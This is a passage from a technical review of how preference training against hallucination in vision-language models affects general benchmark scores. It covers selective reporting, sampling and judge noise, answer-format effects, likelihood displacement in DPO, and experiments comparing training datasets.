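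A similar calculation is possible with real scores from HII-DPO's table, where the 30 score changes average −1.3 points. If only the most favourable benchmark had been reported for each of the eight methods, the average would have been +1.5. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so neither figure estimates the alignment tax. The calculation only shows that choosing benchmarks after seeing the results could turn an average loss into an average gain, even if every reported score were accurate.

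At earlier stages, developers also choose which base model to test, which of several training runs to keep, and whether a method is good enough to publish. These choices would tend to make published averages too favourable. The size of the bias is unknown because developers seldom disclose the tests they ran but left out of their papers.

There is no evidence that the developers in this sample deliberately hid bad results, but it would be a mistake to treat papers with missing scores as having found no change.

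### Ordinary reasons for leaving tests out

Many omissions have innocent explanations. The mDPO and P2-DPO papers are about reducing hallucination, and neither needs a general benchmark to support its central claim. The P2-DPO paper does use TextVQA, but to measure how often the model answers correctly when its attention is already on the right text. That accuracy rose from 66.3 to 70.1 percent with P2-DPO and fell to 65.7 percent with DPO on RLHF-V data. Because the measure covers only a selected subset of questions, it can't replace an ordinary TextVQA score.

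HDPO is a similar case. Fu and colleagues built about 22,000 pairs aimed at three causes of hallucination: attention to irrelevant parts of the image, long answers, and prompts that contradict the picture. They mention a slight improvement on MM-Vet in one sentence and add that they did not expect more from training focused on hallucination. They give no number, so a reader cannot tell whether the score rose by 0.1 points or 2.

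Leaving out a score can even be fairer than reporting it. Fu and colleagues tried to reproduce BPO on the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, for which no BPO-trained weights were available, and got POPE scores below 80. They considered these unexpectedly low, so they left the results out of their comparison table and explained why in an appendix. Publishing the scores beside the others would have misrepresented BPO if the reproduction was faulty, but if it was sound, the table omits a valid bad result. Their explanation at least lets readers consider both possibilities.

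Limited money and computing capacity also help explain missing scores. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet need a language model as judge, and the older GPT-4 judge was outdated by the time CHiP's developers ran their tests. Feng and colleagues say they didn't test newer base models because they had limited computing capacity. These limits are a weaker explanation for skipping every general test, since MMStar is short and needs no judge. They also explain little about PEA-DPO's missing 13B scores, because Feng and colleagues had already trained that model and set up four general benchmarks for the smaller one.

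## How much of a reported change is noise, answer format or the judge

Part of a reported gain or loss can come from how a team ran and scored the test. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B's public weights are fixed, but papers report different scores for it before any preference training. These differences are often larger than the changes the papers attribute to that training.

### One untrained model, several scores

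Each row gives a low and a high published score for untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the method whose paper reports it.

| Benchmark | Low score | High score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1,474.3 (CHAIR-DPO) | 1,510.7 (HA-DPO, DA-DPO) | 36.4 |
| MME cognition | 307.5 (DA-DPO) | 355.7 (HA-DPO) | 48.2 |
| MMStar | 30.3 (PEA-DPO) | 33.3 (RLAIF-V, SymMPO) | 3.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 61.6 (CHAIR-DPO) | 66.1 (DA-DPO) | 4.5 |
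| AI2D | 49.1 (PEA-DPO) | 56.4 (CHAIR-DPO) | 7.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 (DA-DPO) | 82.3 (PEA-DPO) | 18.5 |

Only the LLaVA-Bench gap has a documented cause. Qiu and colleagues ran the official scripts with GPT-4 as the judge, while Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o. The SEED-Bench gap may exist because Qiu and colleagues used about 14,000 of the test's 19,000 questions, while other teams may have used them all.

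The MMStar gap amounts to 45 answers out of 1,500. It must come from the setup, such as the wording of the prompt, the preparation of the images, random sampling of words, or the rule for reading an option out of a reply. MMStar's questions are fixed, so luck in choosing them cannot explain the gap, and a model that always picks its most probable next word should give nearly the same answers every time.

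Zhao and colleagues report the same MME perception score as Qiu and colleagues to the first decimal place, but the two papers' cognition scores differ by 48 points. This gap is stranger because a difference in software or image processing would normally change both scores. Perhaps the two teams ran only the cognition part differently, or one of the scores came from an earlier publication. Neither paper explains the gap.

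Gaps of this size make it unsafe to subtract one paper's base score from another's final score. HA-DPO's 42-point loss on MME cognition would look like a 6-point gain if it were measured from the DA-DPO paper's base score.

A low base score can also make a gain hard to interpret. PEA-DPO raised the model's scores on MMStar and AI2D, but both remained below what other teams got from the untrained model. If the setup marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, part of the gain could come from the model learning to answer in a format the scorer accepts. Feng and colleagues' results do not rule this out.

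### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that could test the same ability, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That comes to 1.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar and 0.4 points on Qiu and colleagues' 14,000 SEED-Bench questions.

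The effect of training is a difference between two scores, and each has its own error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(A)^2 + \text{SE}(B)^2}$$

which is about 1.7 points on MMStar. By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance 5 percent of the time. A change on MMStar would then have to exceed 3.4 points, and none of the changes reported above for LLaVA-1.5 is that large.

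This formula overstates the error, however, because it treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. In fact the base model and the trained model answer the same ones. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores together. If training turns a share $b$ of the answers from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, the change in score is $c-b$, and its standard error is

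$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

The sum $b+c$, called the discordance, is the share of questions on which the two results differ. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports it for pairs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. An agent built on GPT-5 solved 66.0 percent of the tasks and one built on GPT-5.1 solved 64.4 percent, and their outcomes differed on 12.8 percent. At that discordance, the paired standard error is about half the unpaired one.

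*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors. Most papers on preference training against hallucination publish only total scores, so readers cannot work out the discordance. The last column below assumes 13 percent as an illustration.

| Reported change | Points | Standard error, separate questions | Standard error, same questions |
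|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V on MMStar (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | +2.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| HA-DPO on MMStar, in the RLAIF-V paper | −0.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| OPPO on MMBench | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO on SEED-Bench (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Plain DPO, BPO data, on SEED-Bench (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | −8.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Plain DPO, RLAIF-V data, on MM-Vet (Qwen2-VL-7B) | −4.9 | up to 4.7 | up to 2.4 |

The MMBench row assumes all 3,217 questions were used, and the SEED-Bench rows assume 14,000. MM-Vet gives partial credit, so its errors are smaller than the maximum shown.

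The 8.3-point loss on SEED-Bench is far too large to be sampling error. The HA-DPO and OPPO changes are small enough to be chance on either calculation. CHAIR-DPO's developers called its 0.9-point loss comparable performance, but the loss could well be real because SEED-Bench has so many questions. The 4.9-point loss on MM-Vet is about five times as large but less certain to be real.

Yu and colleagues report a 2.1-point gain for RLAIF-V on MMStar. Whether it is significant depends on the discordance, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the discordance is 13 percent, the gain is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant. But the discordance could be higher, because LLaVA-1.5 scores only 8 points above guessing on MMStar, and when a model is guessing, a tiny change in its weights can switch its answer. At 30 percent, the gain would be only 1.5 standard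 errors.

Testing on several benchmarks also makes a false alarm more likely. If training had no effect and a team ran six independent tests, at least one change would look significant about a quarter of the time.

### Variation between training runs

These standard errors apply to two particular sets of weights and do not include the variation from training the model again with the data in a different order. Qiu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with three random seeds and found that the training curves barely differed, but they do not report how much benchmark scores vary between seeds.

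Other experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that the scores can vary a good deal. DA-DPO estimates how difficult each preference pair is using an existing CLIP model, which measures how well a text matches an image, and an existing vision-language model. They tried two of each, training LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of the four combinations.

| CLIP model | Vision-language model | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
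| ViT-L/14 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 65.2 |
| EVA-CLIP 8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 65.5 |
| EVA-CLIP 8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.2 |

Three of the four combinations performed similarly, but the fourth scored about 9 points lower, although each of its two models did well in another combination. Qiu and colleagues describe performance as similar across all four. Scores also varied irregularly with beta. DA-DPO scored 64.8 on SEED-Bench at a beta of 0.2, 58.4 at 0.3 and 62.2 at 0.4, with no obvious reason for the middle value to be worst.

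It seems more likely that runs with this recipe can differ by several points for incidental reasons than that the combinations and beta values have real but irregular effects. Such variation would be more than ten times the sampling error, so a comparison of two methods with one run each could show a large, statistically significant difference that another run would not repeat. Training each version three or more times would settle the question, and the LLaVA-1.5-7B runs took only about seven hours each.

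### How a few answers can move an MME score

A 40-point change in an MME score can come from very few answers, though it can look well measured because MME scores are large numbers. In the 20-image subtasks, which include three of the four on cognition, changing one answer from right to wrong lowers the score by 7.5 points if the image's other answer is right, but by only 2.5 if the other is already wrong.

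The 42-point loss that Zhao and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 could come from as few as six or seven changed answers. More answers probably changed, with some improving and more getting worse, but the published total does not show how many.

LLaVA-1.5 is close to guessing on this part of MME, so we can estimate its standard error from the scoring rule. A model that guesses gets both answers right on a quarter of the images and exactly one right on half of them. Each subtask is scored out of 200, so the score per image averages 75 points with a standard deviation of 75. The standard error is about 17 points for a subtask of 20 images and about 29 points for the three small subtasks combined. The fourth subtask adds further error to the cognition total.

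For a difference between two models tested on separate questions, the standard error becomes 41 points, about the size of HA-DPO's loss. If pairing the models' answers to the same questions halved that error, the loss would be about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. CHAIR-DPO's 60-point gain in cognition for LLaVA-1.5 is also uncertain, at about 1.5 standard errors without pairing and perhaps 3 with it.

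MME perception has more images in total, but its text-reading subtask has only 20, and its subtasks on existence, count, position and colour have 30 each. A similar calculation gives LLaVA-1.5's perception total a standard error of roughly 30 points, or about 45 for the difference between two models' totals if they are treated as independent. HA-DPO's 8-point loss on perception is therefore no evidence of harm. Qiu and colleagues found losses of 101 and 142 points after plain DPO with BPO and VLFeedback data, which are much harder to attribute to chance.

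### Correct answers in the wrong form

Training can also lower a score by changing how the model phrases its answers. LLaVA-1.5 depends on a particular instruction to give short answers. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model, explains that InstructBLIP's training prompts did not make the desired answer length clear, which can teach a model to reply briefly even in ordinary conversation. The LLaVA developers therefore added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to questions that needed a short answer.

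LLaVA-1.5 learned to change the length of its answers in response to one sentence in the prompt. Preference training on long image descriptions could make the model follow that instruction less reliably without affecting its ability to recognize what is in an image. *VaPR* (2025) reports that a model trained on POVID's pairs very quickly learned to rank all of them correctly, which suggests that it was using differences in length and style as well as content.

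On GQA, the model would then lose points for accurate replies written as full sentences. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question where milk is option C, a crude script could read the first letter of "A carton of milk" as a choice of option A.

LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 17 points on GQA with the released BPO weights. For answer format alone to explain this loss, the scorer would have to be rejecting correct answers because of their form on 27 percent of the questions the model previously got right. That rate is high but not impossible.

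Another result from Qiu and colleagues suggests a problem with particular tests. In a separate run of plain DPO on the same data, with beta at 0.2, GQA fell only 3.5 points from the base model, to 58.5, while SEED-Bench fell 18 points, to 47.9. With the released weights, GQA had fallen twice as far as SEED-Bench. A general loss of vision should lower both scores in both models. GQA requires a short free-text answer and SEED-Bench requires choosing an option, so each model may have lost more of its ability to answer in one format than in the other. POPE, which requires only a yes or no, fell by no more than 2 points in either model. The tests also cover different skills, so the pattern does not prove that format was the cause.

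An evaluator can separate the two explanations without retraining anything:

- **Rescore the saved answers.** Apply a more lenient matching rule to the same outputs from both models. If strict scoring gives 62 and 45 but lenient scoring gives 63 and 60, most of the loss was in the form of the answers.
- **Compare option probabilities.** Instead of letting the model write a reply, read off the probability it gives to each option and take the highest. No text needs parsing, so a loss that remains cannot come from option extraction. Rotating the options guards against a new preference for one letter.

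The lenient rule can accept wrong answers. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) asks models for a single word and accepts listed synonyms and plurals, so it would accept both "car" and "cars" but mark a full sentence wrong. A rule that accepts any reply containing the reference word would accept the sentence, but if that word were "milk", it would also accept "There is no milk on the shelf". Longer replies are more likely to match by accident. Checking a sample of the newly accepted answers by hand would show how often this happens.

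*Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often InternVL2-8B gave a reply from which no valid answer could be extracted. This happened in 16.4 percent of replies after DPO and 0.3 percent after the paper's own method, mixed preference optimization. The training was for step-by-step reasoning, so these rates may not carry over to training against hallucination. The failed replies were gibberish or repetition, so a more lenient matcher could not have found correct answers in them. They show real damage to the model, though not necessarily to its vision.

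*Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a clearer case of a model losing an answer format. Ordinary fine-tuning, without preference pairs, on reasoning examples from a single dataset gave the best result on that dataset, but the model could no longer give short answers at all. Adding examples in the required format brought a trade-off between performance on that dataset and on others. The paper's DPO model could still answer directly, but it scored 1.6 to 7.9 points higher on three tests when the prompt asked for reasoning first. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the form of the request and the reply.

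None of these results separates the effects of answer format and perception on the GQA and SEED-Bench score drops after hallucination training, so the share due to format is still unknown.

### The judge's effect on LLaVA-Bench

A LLaVA-Bench score is the model's average rating as a percentage of the reference answers' average rating. Switching to a judge that is equally strict with both sets of answers therefore has little effect on the score, but switching to one that rates the two sets closer together can change it a lot. For example, average ratings of 5.1 for the model and 8 for the reference answers give a score of 64, while ratings of 7 and 8.5 give 82. A change of judge could produce the whole gap between the DA-DPO and PEA-DPO papers, although neither paper publishes the ratings needed to check.

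Changing the judge can change the score by this much on other tests too. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo graded the same answers from one model on MT-Bench, a text-only conversation test. The average fell from 3.36 with GPT-4 to 2.48 with GPT-4 Turbo, a drop of 26 percent. The paper suggests that asking a judge to pick the better of two answers gives more stable results than asking for a score, because there is no objective reason to give an answer a 3 instead of a 4.

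*MMBench-Video* (2024) compared several judges on answers about videos. GPT-3.5's scores were higher than GPT-4's, varied more between versions, and were further from the ratings that two of the researchers gave on 100 questions. A developer who grades the base model with one judge and the trained model with another could therefore report a large change that training didn't cause. Even when the same judge grades both models, the size of the gain depends on the judge, so PEA-DPO's gain of 4.2 points under GPT-4o can't be compared directly with plain DPO's gain of 6.7 under GPT-4.

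LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, which adds further uncertainty. If ratings vary from question to question by about 2 points out of 10, and the reference answers average 8, the standard error of the final score is about 3 points. It could be as high as 5, because the questions share 24 images and errors on the same image may be related. Many published gains and losses on LLaVA-Bench are about the same size as this error, though pairing the two models' ratings by question would reduce it.

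A judge may also give longer answers higher scores, as the earlier results for LLaVA-RLHF and Vision-Flan suggested. LLaVA-Bench includes level of detail in its judging criteria, so some reward for length is intended, but it is hard to tell useful detail from padding.

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) shows how closely a score can follow answer length. The study used an automatic measure of how much of the expected content an answer contains, and the correlation between average length and score across its training methods was 0.97. DPO lengthened the answers of Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images, from an average of 32.7 words to 34.9. The score per word rose only from 0.076 to 0.079, so more than half of the improvement in score corresponds to the extra words. The DPO model also had the highest accuracy, 83.4 percent, on short questions from VQAv2,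 where length cannot help, which suggests that part of the gain was real. The content measure involves no judge, so these results are only indirect evidence about LLaVA-Bench.

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a version of LLaVA-Bench that could help separate accuracy from length. GPT-4V receives the image and the answers from both the original and the modified model, and scores each answer separately for accuracy and detail. If preference training raised only the detail score, the model would be writing more without describing the image more accurately. A single combined rating could show no change when training had made a model more cautious, raising its accuracy score but lowering its detail score.

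## Why training on hallucination pairs can change other abilities

Some of the losses in general scores, such as the 8-point drop on SEED-Bench, are too large to be sampling error. Training on image descriptions can affect other abilities because the DPO loss controls only the relative probability of two answers, while each update changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. This explains how the training could do harm, but there is much less evidence that it caused the measured losses.

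### The DPO gradient

For a single preference pair with margin $M = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)\big]$$

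Training moves the model's weights against this gradient, pushing the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$, scales both pushes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "gradient symmetry" in *ACPO* and blame it for much of the harm DPO does to vision-language models.

The weight and the loss depend only on the margin. Suppose beta is 0.1 and, since training began, the log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer by 10. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) The margin is then 8, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8)$, or 0.371, down from 0.693 at the start. The loss has improved even though the chosen answer is only about a seventh as probable as it was.

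The chosen answer can lose probability despite the upward push because the two answers depend on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_w) \;\approx\; \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of pushing the chosen answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. In a model with only two weights, $g_w$ might be (1, 0) and $g_l$ (1.5, 1). The chosen answer then falls by 0.5 units and the rejected one by 1.75, so the margin between them still grows by 1.25.

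This can happen only if the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the chosen answer's and points in a similar direction. Two descriptions of the same photo often have similar gradients because they share most of their content. Improbable words also tend to have larger gradients than probable ones, so the downward push can become relatively stronger as the rejected answer becomes less probable.

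### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when the loss falls during training but the average log-probability of the chosen answers ends up lower than before. Other teams had already observed this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both probabilities also fell on test data, so the effect extends beyond the training pairs.

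The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so if both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. The training loss does not determine which ones. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Both kinds appeared in experiments where three language models said in one word whether they agreed with a statement. Each DPO run used a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

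Their explanation starts with the vectors a model uses to represent words. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the meaning they share. The remaining direction determines which other words become more likely, and it can point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

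$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracket in the earlier formula, with the sign reversed, so the chosen answer should lose probability when the score is high. Razin and colleagues tested this prediction by training models on sets of 512 text-only pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

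Displacement can also reverse the behaviour training is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals in over 70 percent of the pairs, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. When they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate no longer fell. But they point out that DPO often improves general performance, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

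*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason why a good answer can lose probability. In its analysis, an update makes an answer more probable if the answer wins comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply. An answer that wins 70 percent of its comparisons would therefore become less probable if the model's probabilities implied 80 percent.

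The evidence from vision-language models is less clear. Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 private preference pairs and tracked the implied reward, which is beta times the log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to that under the reference model. With plain DPO, the chosen answers' reward rose early in training and then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to about −25. They present this as likelihood displacement. But at their beta of 0.1, a reward of +2 means the chosen answers' log-probability was still about 20 nats higher than under the reference model. The chosen answers lost only part of an earlier gain, which does not meet the definition of likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

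Their method, ACPO, weakens the downward push on the rejected answer once the margin is large enough, and it kept the chosen reward near +10. When they removed this feature, the POPE score fell from 89.2 to 86.9, but the MMBench score stayed at 83.0. When Liu and colleagues removed the SymMPO term that supports the chosen answer's probability, accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 44.3 to 40.8 percent, while MMStar rose from 34.8 to 36.2. If displacement were the main cause of lower general scores, MMBench and MMStar should have fallen in these tests. Each result comes from a single comparison, but together they link displacement more closely to hallucination than to lower general scores.

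### Why limits on captions do not carry over to other questions

RLHF averages the KL penalty over answers that the model generates to the training prompts. DPO keeps a form of this penalty that covers only the recorded answers. Two models could therefore assign the same probabilities to every training caption, and so have the same loss, but give very different answers on GQA. Even the full KL penalty would not prevent this if the training prompts asked only for captions.

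The formula for a small update also applies to answers outside the training set. For an answer $a$ to a different question about a different image, with gradient $g_a$,

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(a) \;\approx\; \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\; g_a\cdot(g_w - g_l)$$

If the answer depends on weights that the update barely changes, its probability stays about the same. If the chosen captions are usually longer than the rejected ones, the model may learn to give longer replies on all tasks, causing answer-format failures on GQA. The update could also help if it makes the model rely more on colour in the image, because "blue" could become more probable when the object really is blue.

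A small shift in log-probabilities can change a benchmark answer. If a model gives option C a probability of 40 percent and option A 30 percent, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.29 nats, so a relative shift of 0.3 nats towards A changes the answer. At 95 and 2 percent, the shift would have to be almost 4 nats, and the margin in the worked example was 8 nats. Answers the model is unsure about are therefore the easiest to change. Random shifts would correct some wrong answers as well as spoil some right ones, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the training pushed many answers in the same unhelpful direction.

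A low learning rate and a short training run limit drift on all prompts. But developers choose both separately from the loss function, and they can't tell from a low loss on caption pairs whether they chose well.

### Learning the preference without the image

A model can also reduce the loss by learning which kind of text is usually chosen. For example, if the rejected captions tend to mention more objects, the model can make such captions less likely without checking whether the objects are in the image. Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, call this an "unconditional preference" because it does not depend on the image.

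In the test on Bunny, training without the images gave about the same MMHal-Bench score as training with them, or a slightly better one. Ordinary DPO also did not improve steadily with more pairs, which fits the idea that it was making poor use of the images.

The image term in mDPO supports their explanation more directly, because it rewards the model for using the image. With the full method, 27.0 percent of Object HalBench responses contained invented objects. Without the image term, the share was 40.3 percent, close to the 44.3 percent for ordinary DPO.

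The test without images is weaker evidence than it appears. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench rating only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images. The benchmark also has just 96 questions, and two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. For example, the copy trained without images might have become more cautious, while the copy trained with them learned to recognise a few more objects.

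A more direct test would measure the margin on new pairs, with the right image and with an unrelated one. If the margin hardly changed, the preference would depend mainly on the text. Wang and colleagues do not report this measurement. Their results suggest that a model can make little use of the image during preference training, but they do not suggest that this training makes the model worse at using images in other tasks.

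### Faster learning on easy pairs

Qiu and colleagues attribute the loss of general abilities after DPO to easy preference pairs, in which the better answer is obvious. Such pairs are common in the BPO dataset. A CLIP model with no preference training scored the chosen answer as the better match to the image in 77 percent of all BPO pairs and in 89 percent of the caption pairs.

To study how models learn from these pairs, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90 percent of the dataset and tracked implied rewards on the other 10 percent. They ranked the held-out pairs by difficulty and divided them into four equal buckets. No one had labelled the pairs for difficulty, so they used three proxies:

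- **CLIP gap:** how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does.
- **Model gap:** how much more probable the chosen answer is than the rejected one under a vision-language model that has had no preference training.
- **Combined score:** a weighted average of the two gaps after putting them on a common scale.

A larger gap means an easier pair. Rewards rose faster for the easy pairs and stayed lower for the hard ones with all three proxies and all three random seeds. Qiu and colleagues added up the difference in reward between the easiest and hardest buckets over the whole run, and the total was smaller for DA-DPO than for plain DPO.

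These results support the claim that DPO learns mostly from easy distinctions. They are weaker evidence of overfitting in the usual sense, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Almost any training method would learn obvious distinctions first, and the rewards in these curves rose on pairs that were new to the model, which shows that what it learned carried over to similar pairs.

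Easy pairs also lose weight in the update as their margins grow. A pair with $\beta M = 3$ has about an eighth of the weight of a pair with $\beta M = 0.5$. Easy pairs could still dominate the updates early in training, or because there are so many of them, but the reward curves do not measure how much each bucket contributed.

The curves also contain no benchmark scores, so they cannot show that easy pairs caused the losses on GQA and SEED-Bench. Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained a separate model with plain DPO on each difficulty bucket. When they measured difficulty by the CLIP gap, training on the hardest bucket reduced the share of Object HalBench responses with invented objects from 54.7 to 41.3 percent, while training on the easiest reduced it only to 52.7 percent. With the model gap, the two buckets gave almost the same result, 46.7 and 46.3 percent.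 They tested these models only for hallucination, not on GQA or SEED-Bench, so the results don't show whether easy pairs do more damage to general ability.

Removing easy pairs from the training set did not clearly help. Without the easiest half, plain DPO scored 56.3 on GQA and 52.2 on SEED-Bench. It beat the released BPO weights on GQA but not on SEED-Bench, and it beat the paper's own DPO run at a beta of 0.2 on SEED-Bench but not on GQA. If easy pairs were the main cause of the losses, both scores should have improved in both comparisons. DA-DPO scored higher than either DPO model on both tests, but it also raises the effective beta for every pair, so its higher scores do not prove that easy pairs caused the losses.

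Razin and colleagues instead blame pairs with similar answers and recommend pairs whose answers clearly differ. DA-DPO, by contrast, gives less influence to pairs that are easy to tell apart. Both could be right, because they measure different things. The language model can represent two captions almost identically even when CLIP easily detects that one names an absent object. The damage could also differ, since similar answers might cause displacement and easy pairs might teach shortcuts. Training on each difficulty bucket and recording both the chosen answers' log-probability and the general scores would help separate these effects.

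### Why general scores might rise instead

Training against hallucination could also improve general scores. To describe a refrigerator accurately, a model has to recognise what is on the shelves, and it needs the same skill to answer a GQA question about the colour of a carton or an MMStar question about the number of bottles. If preference training improves grounding, meaning that answers depend more on the image, scores on such questions should rise.

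The matched runs by Liu and colleagues give this idea some support. Both mDPO and SymMPO, which add image comparisons, raised MMStar scores more than plain DPO did. But the gains were small, and the methods also changed the model by different amounts.

Several measurements would give different results depending on what the model had learned.

| Measurement | If it learned shortcuts from text or easy pairs | If it learned to use the image better |
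|---|---|---|
| Margin on new pairs, with the image replaced by an unrelated one | Stays about the same | Shrinks sharply |
| General scores after training on the same pairs without images | Change about as much as with images | Lose most of the gain |
| General scores through the training run | Level off or fall while rewards on easy pairs keep rising | Rise as hallucination falls |
| Changes by type of question | Follow answer length or format | Largest where the answer depends on visual detail |

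A single model could become better at recognising objects and worse at giving one-word answers, and a total score would show only the net effect. Wang and colleagues had already trained the two copies of Bunny needed for the second measurement, so running MMStar and GQA on both would have been an easy first test.

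## Experiments on the training data and the rejected answers

If easy pairs, mismatched writing styles or a narrow range of tasks cause the drops in general benchmark scores, changing the training data should reduce those drops. Several teams have changed the data while keeping the model and the loss function the same. Their results suggest that the choice of dataset affects SEED-Bench scores considerably, but they don't show which property of the data is responsible. Many of the most informative experiments on how to produce rejected answers tested the models only for hallucination.

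### Three datasets with the same base model

Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V rated, and on 10,000 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, which people rated. The column below for BPO, a third dataset, gives scores for the weights that BPO's developers released.

| Measure | Base model | BPO (180,000 pairs) | VLFeedback (10,000) | LLaVA-RLHF (10,000) |
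|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| MME perception | 1,510.7 | 1,409.4 | 1,368.5 | 1,415.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
| Responses with invented objects (%) | 54.7 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 58.3 |

BPO looks by far the most harmful on GQA and SEED-Bench, but it is also 18 times as large as the other two sets, so one pass over it involves far more training. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of its amount. MME perception fell most with VLFeedback, so a large loss does not require a large dataset.

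The 17-point fall on GQA is also unusual for BPO data. Qiu and colleagues trained three models themselves with plain DPO on the full BPO set, using beta between 0.2 and 0.4. These models scored 56.8 to 58.9 on GQA, only 1 to 4 points below the models trained on the smaller sets. They scored 47.9 to 55.4 on SEED-Bench, at least 8 points below. BPO data therefore clearly lowered SEED-Bench scores more than GQA scores.

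Of the three datasets, LLaVA-RLHF appears to lower GQA and SEED-Bench scores the least. However, training on it increased the share of responses with invented objects, while only slightly reducing hallucination in AMBER descriptions. The benchmark scores may have dropped so little only because the model learned little from the data.

With DA-DPO, which gives easy pairs less influence, scores were almost the same across the three datasets, at 59.8 to 60.9 on GQA and 64.8 to 65.0 on SEED-Bench. A model can therefore train on all 180,000 BPO pairs without losing much on either test. MME perception scores were still 47 to 104 points below the base model's.

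Wang and colleagues, who developed IPA, also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLFeedback. The model's general scores rose, but it lost 10 points on POPE, compared with 1.2 in Qiu and colleagues' test. The two teams may have used different amounts of the dataset. POPE and MME both consist of yes-or-no questions, so the two results suggest that training on VLFeedback harms yes-or-no answers in particular. GPT-4V may have rated full answers above a bare "yes" or "no", but neither team tested that explanation.

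### Removing the easiest pairs

Qiu and colleagues also ran plain DPO on the BPO dataset after removing the easiest 10, 25 or 50 percent of pairs, as ranked by their combined difficulty score.

| Training pairs | GQA | SEED-Bench | Responses with invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
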